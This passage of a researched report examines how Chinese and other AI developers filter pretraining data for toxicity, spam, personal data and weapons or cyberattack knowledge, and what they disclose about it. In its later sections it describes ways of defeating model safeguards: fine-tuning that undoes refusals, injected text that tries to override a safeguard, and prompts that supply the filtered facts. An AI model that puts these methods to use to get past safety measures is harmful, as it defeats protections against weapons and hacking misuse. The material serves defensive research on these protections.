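| Final size | 1 trillion tokens (4.45 TB), with 100 billion tokens released | 3.8 TB | 35 TB, including 5.2 TB of Chinese web text |
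| Safety steps | Blocked domains and words; toxicity and pornography classifiers; masking of personal data | Sensitive-word rule; toxicity labels | Sensitive-word filter; toxicity scores; handling of personal data |
| Share removed for safety | 14.3% of documents at that stage | Under 15% of the text at that stage | No figure in the main text |
| Safety test | Automatic scoring of 100,000 samples | Hand check of 600 texts | Main results cover general ability only |

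To test WanJuan-CC, Jin and colleagues scored random samples of it and two foreign corpora with Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. They plotted the share of documents scoring above each possible threshold and measured the area under the curve, which equals the average score on a scale of 0 to 100. WanJuan-CC averaged 3.45 for toxicity, compared with 4.02 for RedPajama and 4.48 for RefinedWeb. For sexually explicit content, WanJuan-CC averaged 1.28, RedPajama 2.19 and RefinedWeb 2.42.

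WanJuan-CC also had the lowest scores on the other five measures. However, the scores are averages, so they reveal little about rare but extreme documents. The test is also partly circular because Jigsaw supplied the labelled comments used to train the toxicity filter, so the scoring tool and the filter may miss the same content. The team trained models on WanJuan-CC and RefinedWeb to compare their language ability, but did not test whether the WanJuan-CC model produced less harmful text.

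At that time, foreign open corpora had fewer safety measures. In the Shanghai team's own comparison, RefinedWeb relied on a blacklist of 4.6 million web addresses and a list of unsafe words. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, had a toxicity classifier and masked personal data. RedPajama had none of these measures, and none of the three corpora had a pornography classifier.

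ChineseWebText 2.0 draws on existing corpora instead of raw crawls. Researchers read a few hundred texts from each source and dropped any source in which more than 30 per cent was irrelevant, which removed almost a third of the data. They then applied four rules, on length, the share of Chinese characters, sensitive words and duplicates. Together these removed about 15 per cent of the rest, so the sensitive-word rule must have removed less than that. That rule deletes a text if sensitive words make up more than half of the characters in any line, so a 20-character line with one four-character slur would pass.

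A toxicity classifier then scores and labels the remaining texts but removes none of them. Wanyue Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on four Chinese datasets of abusive and biased posts. They ran it on part of the corpus, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model to judge the texts that scored above 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and retrained the classifier on those judgements. They repeated this process once. After reading samples at different scores, they set the threshold at 0.99. At that threshold, the classifier labelled 1,632,620 of about 1.8 billion texts (0.09 per cent) as toxic.

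In the hand check, 251 of 300 texts labelled toxic were toxic, a precision of 83.7 per cent. Of 300 unlabelled texts, 293 were harmless. The team reports this 97.7 per cent as "specificity", a term that normally means the share of harmless texts a classifier passes. It does not report recall, the share of toxic texts the classifier labels, but the figures allow a rough estimate. The other seven unlabelled texts were toxic, and the same 2.3 per cent of all unlabelled texts would be about 42 million. The classifier correctly labelled about 1.4 million toxic texts, so recall was about 3 per cent if the sample was representative and the test used the same 0.99 threshold.

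Seven texts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, recall would be about 7 per cent. Each text comes with its score, so a developer who wants a cleaner corpus can choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

For CCI3.0-HQ, the Beijing Academy blocked entire websites that it considered harmful or pornographic. It then applied quality rules and a classifier based on the first edition of ChineseWebText. For CCI4.0, a filter removes Chinese passages that contain sensitive words, and a separate model scores each document for toxicity and flags harmful content.

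Another CCI4.0 filter sorts the text into 26 subject areas and discards the 0.5 per cent of each that a language model predicts least well. One area is "Adult", so the filter keeps 99.5 per cent of the text there. Liu and colleagues tested the finished corpus by training a small model on 100 billion tokens. The model averaged 33.1 on tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 32.9 for one trained on the highest-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC.

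Liu's team also drew on earlier corpora, including ChineseWebText 2.0, the Chinese-English *WanJuan* (2023) and two multilingual collections from abroad. ChineseWebText 2.0 contains text from *WanJuan*, so harmful text that one team misses can end up in several later corpora unless another team's filter catches it.

### Evidence from vocabularies

Outsiders cannot inspect most companies' training text, but they can often read a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens (words or parts of words) into which the model divides text. The usual way to build a vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. A long phrase therefore becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

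In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this fact to look for spam. Lead author Qingjie Zhang of Tsinghua University also led the 2026 audit, and some of the team belong to Zhongguancun Laboratory, the first-listed drafter of the national standard on training data. A panel of experts and students read the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and marked those associated with pornography, gambling, unofficial games, online video or meaningless phrases. The team then fine-tuned Zhipu's GLM-4 model on these labels and on Google search results, and used it to classify tokens in other vocabularies. The figures below cover tokens of three or more Chinese characters.

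| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between OpenAI's vocabulary and the Chinese ones is too large to be explained by how the tokens were labelled, but the smaller differences are less reliable. Llama 3's six polluted tokens make up a large share only because it has about 104 long Chinese tokens. DeepSeek's six "adult" tokens include "sex life" and "sexual disease", which could easily come from health advice.

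A clean vocabulary also does not prove that the training corpus is clean. DeepSeek built its vocabulary from a 24 GB sample, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Alibaba extended an OpenAI vocabulary with common Chinese words, so its vocabulary partly reflects OpenAI's data and Alibaba's choice of words.

To estimate how much polluted text lies behind a token, the team used its position in the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding tends to add common tokens first, so a token's number *i* gives a rough idea of its frequency *F*:

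ln *F* = *a* + *b* ln *i*

The team fitted the constants *a* and *b* on four open corpora and tested the method on the Chinese part of mC4, Google's multilingual version of C4. The team estimated that 3.13 per cent of the text was polluted, compared with 2.14 per cent in a manual check.

They then applied the method to GPT-4o, whose token number 185,946 is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 per cent of the training data. When the team added such pages to an open corpus at that rate, her name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o. This makes the estimate plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. The team also describes the 0.5 per cent as a share of all the training data in one place and of the Chinese part in another.

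In the 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach to 11 open corpora. They built a vocabulary from a small sample of each corpus and classified the long Chinese tokens. In the Chinese part of OSCAR, a European multilingual corpus, 83.38 per cent of these tokens were polluted, compared with 25.41 per cent for mC4, 0.75 per cent for the 2023 WanJuan and 0.55 per cent for CCI3. Corpora that specialise in Chinese were generally much cleaner, although the first edition of ChineseWebText (2.35 per cent) was slightly worse than the multilingual ROOTS (2.02 per cent).

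These percentages are shares of long tokens only, not of pages or of all text. Long tokens over-represent spam, which repeats the same phrases. This probably explains much of the gap between the 25 per cent for mC4 here and the 2 to 3 per cent in the 2025 study, which counted Chinese tokens of all lengths. OSCAR's publishers intend it as raw material for others to clean. The classifier was 97.3 per cent accurate in tests, which is too low to reliably rank corpora that all score below 1 per cent.

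The audit's findings are a good reason to update filters often. In Chinese text from Common Crawl, the polluted share was 62.9 per cent in 2023, 34.8 per cent in 2024 and 79.5 per cent in 2026. The team examined only the February crawl of each year, so some of the variation may be due to which sites the crawler visited. But terms for pornography and gambling also changed much faster than ordinary vocabulary. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96.4 per cent appeared in only one corpus.

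A simple keyword list misses some phrases because each part is harmless on its own. For example, "Philippines" (菲律宾) and "apply for a PhD" (申博) are ordinary expressions, but together they are the name of a gambling brand.

Polluted tokens are a narrow measure of safety because the method does not measure abuse, political bias or personal data. Zhang and colleagues point out that abuse and political bias usually depend on the whole sentence, while personal data usually depends on a combination of details.

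### Should developers remove toxic text at all?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption behind filtering that a model trained on less toxic text will be easier to make safe. The Harvard team argues that a model which has seen little abuse forms an internal representation of it that is mixed up with unrelated ideas, so later attempts to suppress abuse will damage other abilities. In a toy experiment with a tiny model, the representation of a rare pattern became more distinct as the researchers added examples of it.

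For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data for every version included the same amount of text from C4, which they treated as clean. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

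Without further treatment, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. On prompts from ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, its average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with 10 per cent 4chan text. The researchers then steered the models, adjusting some of their internal signals away from toxicity as they generated text. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the model trained on clean data and to 16.3 for the one trained with 10 per cent 4chan text, with almost no difference in general language ability. The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the data.

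The pattern was the same with direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to favour better answers. After this training, toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10 per cent model. After fine-tuning on good examples, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

The results also fit earlier work that the Harvard team cites. Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

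But the experiment used a small model and at most 26 billion tokens, a small fraction of a modern corpus, so the best proportion may differ at full scale. Strong steering also damaged the 10 per cent model's language ability more than the clean model's. The result concerns abusive text in English, so it provides little evidence about spam or weapons knowledge.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the steering, and it will then be more toxic. A corpus with 10 per cent toxic text would also exceed the 4 per cent limit in China's national standard.

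Direct Chinese evidence is scarce, and none of the three institutes reports training otherwise identical models with and without toxic text. The closest finding is from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o correctly repeated 96 per cent of normal Chinese tokens but only 54 per cent of polluted ones. The team suspects that the polluted phrases appeared in the model's pretraining data but hardly ever in its later training data. This supports removing spam, and perhaps building the vocabulary from cleaner text. It does not contradict the Harvard result, which depends on using post-training to deal with what the model learned from toxic text.

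A developer can also keep toxic text but label it. The Harvard team tested a method like this for comparison, in which each training document is labeled toxic or non-toxic and users later ask the model for non-toxic text. This reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 19.0 but made almost no difference on a second test. ChineseWebText 2.0 already has the labels needed to try this in Chinese. However, if its classifier's recall is as low as the hand check suggests, most of the toxic documents would be labeled harmless.

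## What Chinese developers disclose about their pretraining data

The companies behind China's best-known models publish much less about their training text than the research institutes do. They release the model and a technical report, but not the corpus. In recent reports, DeepSeek and Zhipu explain how they choose good text, but they don't mention removing harmful content or dangerous knowledge in the sections on pretraining data.

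DeepSeek (2026) issued a model card, a short public document on a model's properties, licence and data, when it launched its V4 models in April. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the fuller technical report. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a successor that also accepts images. *GLM-5* (2026), published in February, describes Zhipu's methods. The table covers the three technical reports' sections on pretraining data and, for DeepSeek, the tests of the base model.

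| Document | Harmful content | Personal data | Dangerous knowledge | Data sources | Measured effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | No mention | No mention | No mention | Web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents | None; tests cover general ability |
| DeepSeek's V4 model card | No mention | Screening "as much as possible" | No mention | Public internet data; licensed data from unnamed suppliers | Tests before training, without results |
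| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | No mention | No mention | No mention | Web pages, PDFs, code repositories, images with text | None; tests cover general ability |
| *GLM-5* | No mention | No mention | No mention | Web pages, code platforms, books, papers | None |

These gaps are weak evidence that the companies skipped a step. DeepSeek writes that V4 largely follows the pre-processing of V3, and Zhipu writes that GLM-5 builds on the pipeline for GLM-4.5, so both may have left existing filters out of their reports. Both companies also run public chatbots in China, so they must pass the filing process, and the national standard on training data requires developers to filter all of it. Companies write technical reports mostly to show other engineers why their models perform well, and describing a pornography filter does little to show that.

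*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys how 55 technical reports describe the filtering of harmful content and sorts the methods into eight types. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) includes a table showing which safety methods each model's report mentions. The table records developers' claims, which may not have been checked, and a developer whose report doesn't mention filtering may still filter thoroughly.

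The missing information matters most to people who build on these models. A start-up that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4 for its own chatbot can't test the corpus, just as one that builds on Llama can't. It also can't learn from the published account which kinds of content DeepSeek tried to remove.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained the two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, with particular emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. The data section of the V4 report describes only one web filter, which removes mass-produced and templated pages. DeepSeek says this is to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on other models' output. The filter probably also catches a lot of gambling and pornography spam, since spammers post the same text thousands of times, but it isn't designed to remove a well-written call to violence.

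Outsiders can learn less about V4 from its vocabulary than they could about earlier models. DeepSeek reused the V3 vocabulary and added only a few special tokens, so the spam tokens in it give no information about the text the company added for V4.

The model card is more informative on personal data. DeepSeek says that pretraining does not require personal information and that it does not intentionally collect any. It excludes credit card numbers and unique identification information from its sources. It acknowledges that public pages and licensed datasets may still contain personal details, and says it screens these out with "technical measures" and tests the data before training. This roughly matches what the national standard requires, but DeepSeek does not name the measures or give an error rate, so readers cannot tell whether they would remove the poster's mobile number from the gardening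 thread in the first section.

DeepSeek also discloses that a small part of its later training data may draw on what users typed into its products. Its researchers write question-and-answer pairs for this stage, and when they use a user's input, they encrypt it and remove anything that could identify the person. The card does not mention the user authorisation that the national standard requires developers to record.

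The September model raises a different problem because it was trained on images as well as text. Its corpus has 45 trillion tokens, of which about 5.6 trillion are multimodal (one for every seven text-only tokens). DeepSeek separately trained the component that processes images on about 47 billion captioned images. If one in a thousand of those were pornographic or violent, the training data would include 47 million such images.

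DeepSeek reports using software to check that captions are relevant to their images and to remove duplicates. For documents that mix text and pictures, a small vision model also scores quality. None of these checks targets harmful images, and a pornographic picture with an accurate caption would pass the relevance check. The national standard requires a separate safety filter for images, so DeepSeek may well have one that it left out of the report.

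### Alibaba, Zhipu and other developers

Alibaba gives a clearer sign that it considers safety during pretraining. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject, safety and other attributes, then used the labels to filter and combine its data. Alibaba does not specify what it did with documents that had poor safety labels. It might have deleted them, used them less often or kept them because they were valuable in other ways.

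Alibaba used a similar process for earlier Qwen models, in which models scored text and people reviewed it, according to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024). The survey also says that OpenAI used a dictionary and a classifier to look for pornography in GPT-4's training data. On this evidence, the two companies disclosed about the same amount in those years.

Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens cover 119 languages and dialects. This corpus would be hard to assess under the national standard, which took effect six months after the Qwen3 report appeared and requires a keyword library and a classifier for each language. Read literally, the standard would require Alibaba to have 119 of each. Alibaba describes a single multilingual labelling system, which is more practical but could work well in Chinese and badly in a language with little labelled text, and an overall accuracy figure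 would not show that difference.

Zhipu writes at greater length about quality. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists web pages, social media, books, papers and code as sources. The team sorted the web pages into groups by quality and trained the model on the best group more than three times. This repetition matters for safety because the acceptance test in the national standard counts a harmful page in that group only once, even though the model trains on it more than three times.

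For GLM-5, Zhipu added a classifier that looks for useful facts in text of medium or low quality. The team trained it on Wikipedia entries and on examples that a language model had labelled. It recovers obscure knowledge that a strict quality filter would discard. But a quality filter also removes some abuse and spam, because they tend to be badly written, and the added classifier could let some of that back in. Zhipu also keeps the mathematics and science documents that language models rate as most educational, which could include a clear explanation of how a nerve agent works.

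*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai developer MiniMax, describes the model's training corpus as "comprehensive and meticulously curated". It lists web documents, academic literature, books, code and question-and-answer material, with extra weight on code, mathematics and science. MiniMax trained the model on 19.9 trillion tokens in the main phase and 9.3 trillion in a later phase with more high-quality text. The paper's categories are much less detailed than the source records the national standard expects. A regulator could in principle ask for those records, but the public sees only the categories.

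Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a total of 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes pretraining on text and images together. When Moonshot announced a later model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, it promised to release the full weights by 27 July 2026. It left the training details to a separate technical report, so customers could use the model before they could read how Moonshot had trained it.

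### Text that other models wrote

Synthetic text can be polite, legal and well written but still repeat another model's errors or opinions, a safety problem that ordinary filters don't address. GB/T 45652 has specific rules for synthetic text only in fine-tuning data, but pretraining corpora now contain a lot of it too, some of which developers add deliberately.

*Hunyuan-Large* (2024), from WeChat's owner Tencent, describes a four-step process for making synthetic data, in which software generates instructions, develops them further, writes responses and then filters the responses. Alibaba also lists synthetic data as part of Qwen3's training data, along with text that one of its own vision models read from a large number of PDF-like documents. People presumably wrote most of those documents, but the model can still add false facts to the corpus, for example by misreading a decimal point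 in a drug dose.

DeepSeek is more selective about machine-written text. For V4.1-Flash it removed text that adds little information, including the output of weaker models and poor machine translations. The team considers such text a hidden form of duplication, because it mostly rewords what the corpus already contains, and warns that it may harm the model over a long training run. The rule does not rule out text from stronger models. DeepSeek also says it is exploring how models could help improve the data, as a basis for large-scale synthetic data in future.

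Zhipu excludes synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text from GLM-5's mathematics and science pretraining data. But during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, it adds synthetic long documents and synthetic records of AI agents working through tasks. Mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, too many for people to check by hand. It's unclear whether the standard's rules for pretraining data or its stricter rules for fine-tuning data would apply to this stage.

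Both companies justify these choices by the quality of the resulting model. Focusing on quality also helps safety when machine-written text is repetitive or wrong, but not when a page is informative and accurate yet carries the slant of the model that wrote it.

Text generated by other models can enter a corpus in two ways. A developer may deliberately train on another model's answers, which is called distillation, or its crawler may collect answers that people have posted online. The finished model could look much the same either way. Records of the text's origin would help distinguish the two, but a web address shows only where the crawler found a page, not whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

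In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia reports that some teacher models, whose answers it used as synthetic training data for its own model, occasionally aligned themselves with "specific political entities" or promoted nationalistic narratives. Nvidia searched for phrases such as "our nation", "our party" and "our values" and removed every example that matched. The report's passage on filtering does not identify the teachers. The removed examples came from a set of more than 18 million meant for training after pretraining, but a pretraining corpus with text from the same teachers would have the same problem.

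Phrase matching is imprecise. It can miss an answer that defends a government's position without using the word "our", and a plain search for "our values" could delete a mathematics solution that tells the reader to put our values into the equation. Nvidia's patterns may be narrower. The company published examples of them, so outsiders can see what kind of text they would miss.

Traits can also pass to a model through stories that contain nothing objectionable. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a later Moonshot model, on thousands of stories about people who help others. Some of the helpers had attended elite universities and some had not. Each group had its own tracer, a distinguishing trait that the researchers could look for in the model afterwards. The researchers also trained models on stories with the tracers swapped, to make sure that the model wasn't simply drawn to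 one of them.

After one pass through 7,216 stories, the model adopted the elite helpers' tracer in 44.7 per cent of test conversations and the other helpers' tracer in 13.0 per cent. After three passes through 2,800 stories, the figures were 65.1 and 22.7 per cent. The researchers had already found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They attribute the pattern to AI assistants taking on the traits of human characters they resemble.

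The pattern did not replicate when the researchers changed the training settings, making each adjustment to the model five times larger and doubling the batch size. They ran only four models per condition, and another AI model judged the conversations. Fine-tuning on a few thousand similar stories is also very different from pretraining, where the same stories would be scattered among trillions of other words. Even so, a filter that scores documents one at a time would have passed every story.

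### How more detailed accounts compare

Some developers outside China publish enough detail for readers to find weaknesses in their filters. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, says the team used search patterns to find email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. These patterns would not catch the mobile number in the gardening thread. Readers cannot tell whether DeepSeek's "technical measures" would catch it.

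The Apertus team also trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including Chinese, and removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each language. A fixed share is easy to apply and explain, but it does not depend on how much of the text is toxic. If 1 per cent of the documents in a language are toxic, even a perfect classifier would remove four harmless documents for each toxic one. If 10 per cent are toxic, it would leave half of them in, and these would make up about 5.3 per cent of the remaining documents, above the Chinese limit of 4 per cent.

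*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, divides its web text into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and 20 levels of quality. The developers could include the resulting 480 groups in different proportions. The pool contained 8 trillion tokens before the final selection. Because the groups are explicit, critics can debate the right share of adult content without having to guess whether the corpus contains any.

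Treating these two projects as typical of foreign developers would be unfair, because both exist partly to make AI research open. So do the Chinese institutes that published WanJuan-CC and ChineseWebText. The Shanghai laboratory's account of its blocked domains, word lists and classifiers is at least as detailed as the one for Apertus. The larger difference is between research projects that publish their data methods and companies that compete on the quality of their data, although Nvidia did disclose an awkward finding in its report.

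Hardly any developers publish tests of how a safety filter changes the finished model, although they already use a suitable method to test quality filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several quality classifiers by using each to sort the same English web text into levels. Engineers then train a series of models of increasing size on each version, using the same schedule to give the better levels more weight. As a check on the experiment, performance on code and science should stay about the same, because only the English web text differs between versions.

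The team also tests the classifiers on a sample with the natural mix of web pages instead of a balanced one. A developer could run the same comparison with and without a safety filter, then measure how often each model produces abuse and how much useful knowledge it has lost. DeepSeek already trains a series of smaller models to guide its choice of data for V4.1-Flash, so it has most of what it would need for this test.

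## Keeping weapons and cyberattack knowledge out of pretraining

Researchers have trained similar models with and without a filter for text related to biological weapons, to test whether a developer can keep a model from learning a subject instead of training it to refuse questions about it. A user may find a wording that gets past a refusal, but a model that never learned the subject cannot reveal it unless someone teaches it first.

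### Why this matters more for open-weight models

The operator of an online chatbot can scan questions and close suspicious accounts, but a developer has no such control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, after it has processed a small batch of text. At the speed of the team's own tests, which used two specialised chips, 500 steps would take less than an hour.

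ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which favour open weights, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their systems closed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that plans to publish its weights has fewer safeguards to choose from, and the training data is one of the few things it fully controls.

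The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On a test built from 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on.

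### What Chinese official documents exclude

The clearest official instruction to leave out weapons knowledge is a single clause in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Under this clause, developers should select training data strictly and exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields", such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

TC260 does not define "sensitive", so the clause could cover only weapon designs, which rarely appear on the open web, or much of the published research on toxicology, nuclear physics and infectious disease. The clause has no threshold, test or list of subjects, so two developers could both claim to follow it and remove very different amounts of text.

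In one entry of the same document, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to make or obtain these weapons, and that it could help design cyber weapons by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. But the exclusion clause does not include cyberattacks among its examples. The technical measures listed under cyberspace risks address tampering with AI systems and the output of sensitive data, and do not limit what a model knows about hacking.

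TC260 also calls for better tracing of AI use to prevent misuse such as making weapons of mass destruction, but a company cannot trace how people use private copies of an open model.

TC260 kept the exclusion clause in the 2025 edition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The committee also noted that some systems look up documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, China Daily reports. Excluding text from the training data does not remove it from the documents a model looks up later.

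In the 2026 edition, TC260 gives cyberattacks their own category of risk. It warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that AI agents may attack other systems while pursuing a legitimate task. It also expects defences based on fixed rules to struggle against attacks that adapt.

The tests in the national standards are based on 29 risks, which include neither weapons expertise nor hacking skills, so a technical paper on the genetics of a dangerous virus would normally count as clean. An official could perhaps stretch the entries on terrorism or national security to cover explicit instructions for making a weapon. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the 2024 draft, gives this reading some support, because its introduction says the drafters' idea of safety includes people's physical safety.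 Even under that reading, the acceptance test allows up to 4 per cent of sampled items to be bad, and a far smaller share of technical papers could be enough to teach a model the subject.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist text, in a phase similar to the mid-training described in the previous section.

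The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. The facts it covers are harmless in themselves, but a model that knows them is more likely to know dangerous ones.

The team designed a filter with two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject to make a blocklist. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the corpus, so 91.58 per cent of the web documents needed no further checks. A classifier then assessed the rest and removed those about the target subject. The team had trained it on about 198,000 documents, including general biology texts, so that it could distinguish general biology from the target subject. Running it took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the language model.

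For the main experiment, the researchers removed every web document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents. In the later phase, they filtered one model's data with the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36 per cent of the documents, and another's with both the blocklist and the classifier, which removed 4.96 per cent. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

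Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

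On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some ability. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

The filter's effect on harmless biology knowledge is less certain. The team tested this knowledge with questions from school and college courses, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. A filter like this probably does the most damage in those two fields, so the test missed the losses that were most likely.

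The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and used only 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training. An attacker with more text and time might do better.

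These models are also small by current standards. Moonshot's latest model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many, and DeepSeek trained its V4 models on about 60 times as much text. A larger model may be better at using related subjects to fill gaps in its knowledge. The result is good evidence that filtering can work, but it does not show how well filtering would work on a leading Chinese model.

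### Filtering compared with unlearning

Filtering comes too late for a developer that has already trained its model. The main alternative is unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which adds small trainable components to several layers of the finished model. These components learn to leave the model's internal signals unchanged on ordinary text but turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, which disrupts the model's processing of the harmful subject.

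The table compares the two methods under different attacks.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Weaker than circuit breaking, but better than no safeguard | Stronger |
| Automatically generated text that tries to override the safeguard | Stronger on average | Weaker on average |
| Fine-tuning on text about the filtered subject | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
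| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Unaffected | Quickly fails |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage containing the answer | Fails | Fails |

The Wikipedia result is a practical problem for open models because companies routinely fine-tune them on their own documents and could disable circuit breaking by accident. An attacker could also disable it without finding any specialist text.

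Filtering has a different weakness, in that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. This matches the retrieval risk that TC260 described in 2025. To test it, the team used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still understand text containing facts they hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this and also made the model more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

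How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone with a search tool could use it without the model, so the model's extra help is probably limited. That argument is convincing when the user needs a single fact from a readable abstract, but less so when they need help understanding and combining twenty specialist papers.

The team also tried teaching the models false information. It had another AI model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the later phase of training. This did not clearly work better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning a filtered model on the false documents often raised its score. The researchers suspect that the documents still familiarised the model with the subject, which helped it guess.

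### Which developers filter out dangerous knowledge

In 2025, developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the result. In China, the recent DeepSeek and Zhipu reports compared in the previous section do not mention dangerous knowledge in their accounts of pretraining data.

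Moonshot disclosed more when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks, but kept the material that teaches general coding.

The company seems to have done this after pretraining. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found cyber-related content and vulnerability research exercises in its mid-training corpora and reinforcement-learning environments, and removed them. If it removed nothing else, the model could still have learned about security from the much larger pretraining corpus.

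Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* identifies as xdev-bench-hard. K3.1 Pro still solved 81.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, so its failure rate was twice as high. It also did better than its predecessor, so the restrictions slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not reverse it. Nobody outside the company had verified these results when the news reports appeared.

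The drop may have been so small because of the stage at which Moonshot removed the data. Cyberattack knowledge may also be harder to separate from useful knowledge than biology is. Facts about a particular virus appear mostly in specialist documents, but finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one. To learn which explanation matters more, Moonshot would have to remove the same kind of data from pretraining as well and repeat the test.

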